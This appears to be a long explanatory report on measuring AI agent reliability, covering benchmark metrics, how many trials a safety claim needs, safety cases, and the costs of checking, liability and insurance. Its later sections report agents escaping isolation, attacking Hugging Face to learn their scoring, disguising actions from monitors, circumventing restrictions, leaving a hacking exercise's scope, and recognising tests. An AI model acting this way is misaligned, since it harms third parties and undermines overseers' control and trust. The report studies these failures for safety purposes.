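Benchmarks that allow several tries at each task can report two very different numbers. Pass@k is the share of tasks an agent completes at least once in k tries, while pass^k is the share it completes in all k. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in eight tries, but it has only a 43% chance of succeeding in all eight. Even an agent that succeeds 97% of the time has only a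 54% chance of succeeding in all of 20 tries.

A mathematician looking for a proof can use pass@k, because one correct proof is enough and a computer can check it. Someone who has an agent reconcile the accounts every night needs pass^k, because the agent has to succeed on every run.

Repeated attempts at the same task are seldom independent, though. METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The next table compares an agent that has a 50% chance on every task with one that follows a simplified version of this pattern, always passing a third of the tasks, always failing a third, and having a 50% chance on each of the rest.

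| Tries | Pass@k, 50% on every task | Pass^k, 50% on every task | Pass@k, mixed tasks | Pass^k, mixed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 12.5% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 66.5% | 33.5% |

Both agents score 50% on a single try. The first is useless for any job that must succeed eight times in a row, while the second can do a third of the jobs every time. If an operator knows which jobs those are, they can safely stop watching them, at least as far as ordinary success is concerned. This is one reason a low average score doesn't justify supervising every job equally.

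### What else reliability includes

An operator also wants to know whether an agent can handle a website timeout and recognize when it is probably wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defines twelve measures to cover them.

Consistency is whether an agent that repeats a task gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources. Robustness is how much of its success rate the agent keeps when tools fail, data arrives in a different format or the user rephrases the request. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. Safety, defined narrowly here, covers how often the agent breaks constraints, such as a ban on deleting data, and how much harm follows. The overall score leaves out safety because an average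 would hide a rare disaster.

In tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, accuracy rose much more than reliability over 24 months of releases, and the leading developers' models had similar reliability scores. This helps explain why an operator might see better benchmark results every few months without feeling able to supervise less.

The comparison is less damning than it sounds, however, because of how they score consistency. For each task they compute (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate over repeated runs. An agent that always fails gets a perfect 1, and one that succeeds half the time gets 0. A model that progresses from never solving a task to solving it half the time has become more capable and, on this measure, less consistent. Some of the lag between accuracy and reliability is what one would expect while models are partway through learning to do harder tasks. Similar steps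 and similar resource use also make up two-ninths of the overall score, and plenty of operators don't mind how an agent reaches a correct answer. (An auditor would.)

Predictability probably has the most direct effect on how much autonomy an operator can grant. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 cases right, but the job requires 95. A reviewer then has to find and correct 15 of the 20 errors. If the agent's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the reviewer has to read about 75 cases to find them. If the agent is always less confident when it is wrong, the reviewer can start with the least confident cases and stop after 15. Two agents with identical accuracy can therefore need very different amounts of supervision, and an operator can't tell from accuracy alone which one needs more.

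### Passing the test without doing the job

So far, success has meant passing an automated check. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, takes real problems from open-source software projects and counts a change as correct if it passes the project's tests. In a study METR published in March 2026, people who maintain such projects rejected about half of the changes that had passed, citing code quality and breaches of the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). If 80% of an agent's attempts pass the tests and maintainers accept half of those, only 40% of its attempts are ready to use.

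Half is too high an estimate of how much of the work is worthless, because maintainers also reject people's code and a rejected change may need only a small revision. A programmer who reads every change to keep the code tidy would keep doing so however safe the agent became, so this part of the caution is friction rather than a response to risk.

The November update suggests that the difference between passing a test and doing good work has outlasted several generations of models. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest on its capabilities index.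 None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

Developers have also begun to publish success rates for their own work, as OpenAI did in *Research acceleration* (November 2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. An operator who knew only the 46% figure would supervise training-run checks too much and complex inference coding too little.

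In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what agents do at work. He extrapolated METR's chart with Epoch AI's index and estimated that the best models in September 2026 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. His estimate was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that those figures were about 12 and 9 minutes.

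Part of this difference comes from comparing different models. When Naam matched the models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41, though these still rest on an extrapolated benchmark figure. Real work also includes requests that nobody could complete as written, and if more than a fifth of requests are like that, even the most capable agent has no 80% horizon at any length. But even if Naam's ratios are several times too high, agents succeed much less at work than on the benchmark, and operators see only how they do at work.

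### How much of the gap remains

In METR's first estimates, Claude Opus 4.5, the model behind Anthropic's comparison, had an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The 42-minute turns are about a seventh as long as the model's 50% horizon, but they look too long against its 80% horizon. The units still don't match, but because the gap reverses when the success rate changes from 50% to 80%, it is not a good measure of users' caution.

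When the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%, the length of task Opus 4.6 can complete falls by about nine-tenths. At 99%, that length may be close to zero, though nobody has measured it.

Some jobs don't need an 80% success rate, let alone 99%. In a discussion of *METR Time Horizons*, one commenter argued that an agent needs a higher success rate when success is hard to verify or failure does more damage. A programmer whose tests catch most mistakes, and who can discard a bad change, can let an agent with a 50% success rate work alone for hours and rerun it if it fails. If that programmer still approves every command, the agent's unreliability does not explain this well. For a firm that sends an agent's letters straight to customers, unreliability may explain most or all of the lag. Stating capability at the success rate a job requires therefore removes much of the lag where checking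 is hard, but much less where checking is easy and automatic, as in much programming.

When operators limit an agent's autonomy because it often fails, their decision is evidence that the agent is unsafe only if its failures cause harm. If the failures only waste an afternoon, the operators have learned that the agent is unproductive.

Newer models can complete longer tasks, but their 80% horizons are still much shorter than their 50% horizons. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons roughly one-fifth as long as 50% ones, and for Opus 4.6 the fraction was about one-tenth. METR describes the two trends as very similar over the long run, although they sometimes diverge for a while. From GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon rose by two-thirds while the 80% horizon fell from 32 minutes to 27. If the 80% horizon stays at one-tenth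 of the 50% horizon and both double every 3.6 months, it will take about a year for models to go from completing tasks of a given length 50% of the time to completing them 80% of the time.

At that pace, operators' experience goes out of date quickly. When Pan and colleagues found so many agents limited to ten steps, teams were still using models such as o3, whose 50% horizon METR estimated at about two hours. Now that horizons are around a working week, a limit that made sense then may be far too tight, or may still be right for a job that has to succeed every time. A team can find out by running its own tasks repeatedly on the new model and counting how many succeed on every run.

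## What testing can show about serious failures

A team can estimate how often an agent finishes a job by running the job fifty times and counting the successes. That doesn't work for the failures operators fear most, such as wiping a customer's records or attacking another company's computers, because fifty runs usually won't distinguish an agent that does this once in a thousand runs from one that never does. A developer may reasonably believe its model is safe because it knows how its staff trained the model and has watched them use it for months without trouble, but this wouldn't demonstrate safety to a sceptical bank.

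### How many clean runs a claim needs

Suppose an agent has the same small probability p of a serious failure on every run, and that no run affects another. The chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the value of p at which such a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

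Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n independent trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
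| Under 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Under 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| Under 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, and a developer who believes it is zero may be right. But an operator has to plan for any rate the record doesn't rule out. A firm that runs an agent 1,000 times a day, and knows only that it fails seriously less than once in 10,000 runs, can't rule out a serious failure about every ten days.

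AI developers can collect trials quickly because they can run many copies of a model at once. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for one set of experiments in July 2026. Developers could therefore run enough trials to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000. It is harder to make those trials resemble real use closely enough to count as evidence.

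### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, considers aircraft software required to fail less than once in a billion hours. Under the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

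Littlewood and Strigini also described how to predict future reliability from a clean record. Someone who starts with no view of the failure rate and then sees a system run for T hours without failing should put the chance of another t hours without failure at roughly T / (T + t). After one month without failure, the chance of a second is about 50%. Being 99% confident in the coming month would require a clean record of 99 months. They concluded that no method then available could justify the billion-hour claim, and recommended assigning software to jobs whose reliability requirements were modest enough to check.

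Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND made the corresponding calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The American road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

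Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has driven much of the required distance by carrying passengers. Its published safety data covered 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel by September 2025, with about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. For serious injuries, this is a good answer to Kalra and Paddock. It was less than half the 275 million miles needed for deaths, but Waymo was adding about 30 million miles a quarter. At that pace it would reach the total around the end of 2026, and sooner if the fleet kept growing.

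However, 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies. The human figure counts every death, whoever caused it. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a person was killed. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Waymo also keeps changing its software and the places where it drives, so its total mileage mixes several systems and many kinds of road.

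Serious failures were easier to measure for Waymo than they are for AI agents, because crashes are hard to miss and governments have counted human crashes for decades. An agent's failures can go unnoticed, and nobody keeps comparable figures on how often office workers make mistakes such as deleting the wrong database.

### When clean runs count for less

The rule of three assumes independent trials. Suppose a developer runs an agent through 300 scenarios 100 times each, for a total of 30,000 runs. If the agent always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the developer has run only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. Agents that can communicate weaken the assumption further, because bad behavior can spread from one agent to hundreds of others. An average failure rate is then of little use, since the system may produce thousands of clean runs followed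 by hundreds of failures in one afternoon.

The trials must also represent the intended use. If one real situation in 1,000 is unlike anything in the tests, clean trials don't show how often the agent fails in those situations. It could fail in all of them, which would make its overall failure rate 1 in 1,000 however many trials it had passed.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI relied on its existing tests before giving some staff access to the model. Earlier models usually gave up when they reached the limits of their environment, but this one kept trying and sometimes got around restrictions that its predecessors had left alone. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that follows each whole session, and then restored limited access.

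When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. This is encouraging, but the set was small, and tests built from known failures are best at catching the same failures again. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring access, though this covered only use by staff. Earlier the same month, OpenAI agents in a separate evaluation had attacked another company.

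Someone also has to notice a failure for it to count. If monitors catch a fraction d of serious failures, n apparently clean trials give an upper bound of 3/(nd) on the failure rate, so missing half of the failures doubles the bound. METR found that the July agents had disguised what they did in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, which made their records less dependable, though all the examples it saw were small.

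Tests also provide less evidence if the model can tell it is being tested. Suppose it recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Then only 300 of 30,000 clean trials provide evidence about how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the bound goes back to 1 in 100. Nobody knows the actual percentage, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down in its reasoning. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, OpenAI added a clarification that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to weigh the results alongside its findings on the model's awareness of evaluations.

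Believing that a situation is a test could also make a model behave worse. Anthropic reported four incidents in which it had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet. An agent that mistakes a real company for part of an exercise may do things it would otherwise refuse to do, so these tests were unintentionally unrepresentative.

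### Safety cases

In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, companies often make a safety case, a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A test score is at most one piece of that evidence. An agent's score stays the same whether it tidies a test database or a hospital's patient records, but the safety case has to change because a mistake would have different consequences.

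For the coding agent that fixes bugs while the programmer is away, a safety case might claim that it can work overnight on one project without risk to customers. The argument could be that the agent has no access to customer data, a monitor stops dangerous commands, and staff can undo any change before it reaches the public. Each step needs its own evidence, such as attempts to get past the access controls or a rehearsal of the recovery procedure. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step, which is hard to do with a single test score such as 94%.

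Dividing the argument into parts can also greatly reduce the number of trials needed to test a demanding claim. Suppose an agent can cause harm only if it both escapes its sandbox, the restricted environment in which it runs, and gets past a monitor. If each barrier fails in fewer than 1 in 100 serious attempts, and they fail independently, both fail in fewer than 1 in 10,000. Testing each barrier takes about 300 attempts, so 600 trials seem enough to support a claim that would take 30,000 to test directly.

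Most of that saving depends on the two barriers failing independently, but an agent clever enough to escape the sandbox may also be unusually good at deceiving the monitor. In the extreme case, where every attempt that beats the first barrier also beats the second, the evidence supports a rate no lower than 1 in 100. A safety case would have to defend the assumption of independence explicitly, and a reviewer of an AI system should probably spend the most time on that assumption.

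OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has seen before.

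Safety cases also fail in older industries. Fourteen people died when a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and had treated the work largely as paperwork. A developer that already believes its model is safe could easily make the same mistake.

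### What developers assumed in 2026

The July evaluation was meant to measure how well OpenAI's agents could hack. OpenAI had reduced some safeguards to see their full ability, as its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains, and relied on isolation to keep the agents away from one another and from outside systems. According to METR, about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

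METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, so the details are less certain than the main events. A team member's separate account in Planned Obsolescence is titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which suggests that OpenAI was not alone in misjudging what the agents would do.

OpenAI had some warning before the attack on Hugging Face, but noticing a problem was evidently not enough to stop it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on OpenAI's own account, dates the start of the company's security response to 5 July, after an internal service that the agents were using became unstable. METR dates the start of the attack to 11 July.

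OpenAI had also misjudged which activities to monitor. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated on staff use and frontier training, which it considered the riskiest, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model at the time. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

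In August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a more capable model it was preparing, had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its safety rules, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Those rules, set out in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, require safeguards at that level even while a model is in development. OpenAI therefore acted on a danger it had not confirmed, pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and keeping its largest planned run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described this as the first time the company had paused any development over safety. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with stronger protections against harmful hacking, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

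A real incident tested the new arrangements on 20 September, when an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot, which the isolation should have prevented. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added a central control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

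OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new isolation, according to *Securing our frontier model training environment*. By November it had set out its approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment (training a model to behave as intended) can yet prevent harm alone. By default, its employees must use an automatic reviewer that sends its coding agent's risky actions back to them.

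The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was also surprised in July, when agents went outside the scope of a hacking exercise it had given them. The agents had live internet access and ran with the models' safeguards against misuse switched off. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports 19 out-of-scope actions in 122 runs across seven models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project, but the project's developer refused it.

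The institute found no resulting harm in the outside world. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute is adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, and has searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour.

The unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, or about 8%, but every run used the same exercise, so this rate is a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions, but this is also weak evidence. If the institute divided the runs evenly, each model had about 17, and 17 clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 16%.

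A developer needs thousands of clean trials to support a claim that serious failures are rare, but a handful of failures can be enough to reject it. Mythos 5's record rules out any claim that the model reliably stays within its task under these conditions. According to iTnews, the institute says the conditions do not reflect how customers use the model.

### Mistaken and cautious

These events give operators good reason to discount a developer's confidence. OpenAI was wrong about its isolation and about which activities most needed watching, and its tests missed how a persistent model would behave. Anthropic believed some of its tests were offline when they weren't. Both companies had more expertise than almost any operator and were running the models on their own systems or in exercises they had chosen.

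But the companies also found many of the problems themselves and made sacrifices in response. OpenAI delayed research, used a lot of computing power for monitoring and put its largest planned training run on hold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause. Neither company stopped developing more capable models.

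The public record consists of problems that somebody caught, so it is hard to say which reading deserves more weight. A developer that looks harder will report more incidents, and one that reports none may have safer models or poorer monitoring. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million older transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious as its four known incidents. That is much better than not looking, but it depends on Claude recognising misconduct by Claude. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) urges the rest of the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", though few operators can do that yet.

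The incidents are also better evidence about developers' judgement than about the products operators buy. Most involved unreleased models, reduced safeguards or both, and an accountant's assistant has different tools and a different task. An operator can't apply the 8% figure from the British exercise to invoices, but it can reasonably conclude that a developer's assurance is weaker evidence than it seemed in June.

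Suppose a hospital refuses to let any agent act alone until someone proves that it fails less than once in a million runs. The hospital will turn away safe and unsafe agents alike, because neither can show the three million representative trials needed for proof. The refusal may be wise where a mistake could kill a patient, but it is friction, and an outsider can't infer from it that the agent is dangerous. OpenAI's decision to suspend staff access to its long-running model is closer to a safety signal, because it depended on how the model behaved. The company acted because the model had bypassed restrictions that earlier models had not bypassed, and it restored limited access after testing new safeguards.

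## The costs of checking, error and blame

Most operators decide whether to pay someone to check an agent's work based on a rough idea of how often it fails and what a failure would cost them. Few insist on proof that it is safe. The decision also depends on wages, contracts, insurance and law, so two operators can reasonably give the same agent very different amounts of autonomy.

### When a check pays for itself

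Suppose a company uses an agent to prepare payments to suppliers. The agent gets a payment right with probability p, and a wrong one costs the company L. A reviewer who looks at each payment costs c and catches a share d of the errors. Without the reviewer, the company loses (1 − p)L per payment on average. The reviewer removes a share d of that loss, so the check pays for itself when

(1 − p)dL > c

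If the agent is right 98% of the time, an error costs $5,000, and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, each check saves an average of $80 (0.02 × 0.8 × $5,000). If a check costs $50, the company should keep the reviewer. If an error costs only $500, each check saves an average of $8, so the company loses an average of $42 per check.

Setting the two sides equal and solving for p gives the success rate above which checking stops paying:

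p = 1 − c/(dL)

In the $5,000 case this is 98.75%. The next table keeps c at $50 and d at 80% and varies the loss. The last column uses the rule of three to estimate how many clean runs the company would need in order to show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the agent had passed the threshold.

| Loss from an error | Checking stops paying above | Clean runs needed to show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
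| $500 | 87.5% | 24 |
| $5,000 | 98.75% | 240 |
| $50,000 | 99.875% | 2,400 |
| $500,000 | 99.9875% | 24,000 |

A loss ten times larger requires ten times as much evidence. A company that makes 250 such payments a year could collect 240 clean runs in about a year, but 24,000 would take almost a century. It would have to keep checking the largest payments even if the agent had passed the threshold long ago.

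The 80% catch rate is an assumption, and reviewers who have stopped reading carefully may catch far fewer errors. If they catch only 20%, a check in the $5,000 case saves $20, less than the $50 it costs. Unchecked errors would still cost an average of $100 per payment, so if a clerk could do the job for less than that, including the cost of the clerk's own mistakes, the company should give the job to the clerk.

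### Why programming came first

Programmers can often check an agent's work automatically and undo it if it is wrong. Suppose an agent's code is right 80% of the time, a bad change wastes $50 of effort, and a set of tests that costs $1 to run catches 80% of the bad changes. The tests save an average of $8 per change. Paying a person $50 per change to catch the same errors would cost more than it saved. This is why even an unreliable coding agent can work for a long time without human approval.

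Reversibility keeps L low. Zheng and colleagues classify a coding agent's commits to a source-control repository, which stores every earlier version, as reversible, but not the commands an agent sends to an industrial chemical process. Some programming actions, such as deleting a live database, are also irreversible, so a programmer has good reason to read those commands before they run.

In law, checking work can take almost as long as doing it. Suppose a lawyer needs $1,000 worth of time to write a brief and has a 1% chance of making an error that costs $100,000. An agent's draft has a 5% chance of such an error. Checking the draft takes $900 worth of time, because the lawyer has to read the cases and think through the argument. The check catches 80% of the errors.

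| Method | Cost of time | Expected loss from errors | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawyer writes the brief | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Agent writes it, nobody checks | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Agent writes it, lawyer checks | $900 | $1,000 | $1,900 |

The agent saves the firm only $100, before paying for the agent. If the check cost $200, the same agent would save $800. This reasoning also applies to a diagnosis or an audit.

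The share of legal professionals using generative AI for work rose from 31% to 69% in a year, according to a report cited by Snape (2026) in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*. But lawyers remain fully responsible for what they file. In June 2026, Rhode Island's Supreme Court issued guidance requiring them to verify AI-generated citations and legal assertions. A lawyer can confirm in a minute that a cited case exists, but has to read it to confirm that it supports the argument.

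Seven of the 13 insurers in the survey had seen more AI-related claims against lawyers over the past year. This suggests that some lawyers are checking too little, though claims could also have risen because twice as many lawyers were using AI.

### The value of waiting

An operator may delay delegating work to an AI agent even when it would already be profitable. Suppose a company can rebuild its claims department around an agent for $60,000, which it can't get back. Today's agent would save $5,000 a month for two years, a net gain of $60,000. A model due in six months would save $9,000 a month. If the company waits for that model, it saves $162,000 over the remaining 18 months, a net gain of $102,000. If it starts now and has to pay another $60,000 to rebuild for the new model, its net gain is only $72,000.

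The company should wait, because rebuilding twice costs more than the early start saves. But if each rebuild cost only $10,000, starting now and switching later would gain $172,000, compared with $152,000 for waiting. Rapid improvement is a reasonable assumption for now. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons more than triple in six months, though savings may not grow as fast.

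Uncertainty can also justify delay. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1986), by the economists Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel, showed that, under reasonable assumptions, a firm may do best to postpone an irreversible project until its benefits are twice its cost. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of saving a company $100,000 over a year and a 10% chance of causing a permanent loss of $500,000. Using it now is worth $40,000 on average. If other companies' experience would show within six months whether the agent would cause the loss, waiting is worth $45,000 on average, because the company gives up half the savings but avoids the loss. But if every company waits, there will be no experience to learn from.

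Operators can reduce the value of waiting by making smaller commitments. Zheng and colleagues propose a framework in which a company can start an agent as an adviser, let it act under supervision once the company can reliably undo its mistakes, and move it back to advising if conditions change. The value of waiting is a good explanation for why a company delays reorganising a department. It is a poor explanation for why a programmer approves every command, because a programmer can reverse a change in settings within seconds.

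### Who takes the blame

In the checking formula, L is the loss to whoever makes the decision, which may be larger or smaller than the loss to society. If an agent wrongly rejects a customer's claim and the customer never finds out, the error may cost the company nothing, and the company will check too little.

A manager may check an agent's work more than is worthwhile for the company. Suppose an error costs the company $5,000 but could cost the manager who approved the agent a promotion worth $50,000. For the manager, checking is worthwhile until the agent is right 99.875% of the time, rather than 98.75%. Because the company pays for the reviewer, the manager may want to check even beyond that point.

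In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) describes how people can be blamed for failures they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber's software did not recognise her as a pedestrian. The car's built-in safety features would probably have stopped it in time, but they were off while Uber's software was driving. Within days the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

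The driver was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. But Uber had asked her to watch a machine that rarely needed help and take over at the last moment, which people do badly.

Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians couldn't see from their screens what had happened, the cause emerged slowly, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer. Moral crumple zones are more likely to form when an accident is publicised immediately and someone nearby seems to have been able to prevent it. If an agent asks for approval before every action, there is always such a person.

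*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a case where a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous drug and a nurse gets the blame for missing the mistake. A nurse who expects to be blamed has a reason to double-check every recommendation or avoid the chatbot. The hospital may have the opposite incentive, because her sign-off on each recommendation gives the hospital some protection even if she has no time to read them. Some of the human involvement in usage data may be this kind of sign-off.

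Reducing a person's control doesn't necessarily shift responsibility to the AI or its developer. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which an AI system left human overseers with six, four, two or only one option. Participants held the AI and its developer no more responsible when they had one option than when they had six.

### What jurors might think

Doctors have reason to wonder who would be liable for an AI system's mistake. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Legal scholars have worried that malpractice law would discourage doctors from following AI advice.

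Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this with 2,000 American adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and extended it to Germany. Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The American averages in the newer study were:

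| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Whichever dose the doctor gave, the choice was rated about 0.4 points more reasonable if the AI had recommended it. Physicians' opinions matter more in Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts. The study's 248 German physicians gave an average rating of 6.03 to doctors who accepted the AI's standard advice and 5.31 to doctors who rejected it.

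Fear of blame could therefore make a doctor defer to an AI system instead of resisting it. The effects were small, though, and every average was on the favourable side of the scale. The fictional doctor made the final decision, so the experiment doesn't show how jurors would judge a hospital that let an AI system prescribe alone.

### Insurance exclusions

Insurance lets an operator exchange a large, uncertain loss for a regular premium. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that, until recently, ordinary business policies covered AI-related losses because they did not exclude them, which coverage lawyers call "silent AI". Insurers have begun to add exclusions. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion in 2025 for policies that cover company directors, professional errors and fiduciaries.

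ISO drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on. In January 2026 it added optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, defined as any trained system that can create content such as text, images or code.

Insurers have little loss history to base prices on, and one AI error can repeat many times. Lyons describes a miscalibrated vision system that approves an entire defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims. In the payments example, an agent that makes independent errors in 2% of 1,000 payments costs the company about $100,000, fairly predictably. An agent with a 2% chance of getting all 1,000 wrong costs the same on average, but when it fails the company loses $5 million. The checking formula treats the two agents alike, but a company that could not survive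 a $5 million loss should treat them differently, and so should an insurer with many customers using the same model.

Nobody knows how many policies now contain these exclusions. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the American insurance agents' association Big “I”, reports that seven insurers made over 60% of the filings for generative AI exclusions early in the year. But filing a form only allows an insurer to use it. Most insurers were still silent on AI in September, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). In October, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reported that the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, who opposes broad exclusions, described "very limited claim activity to date".

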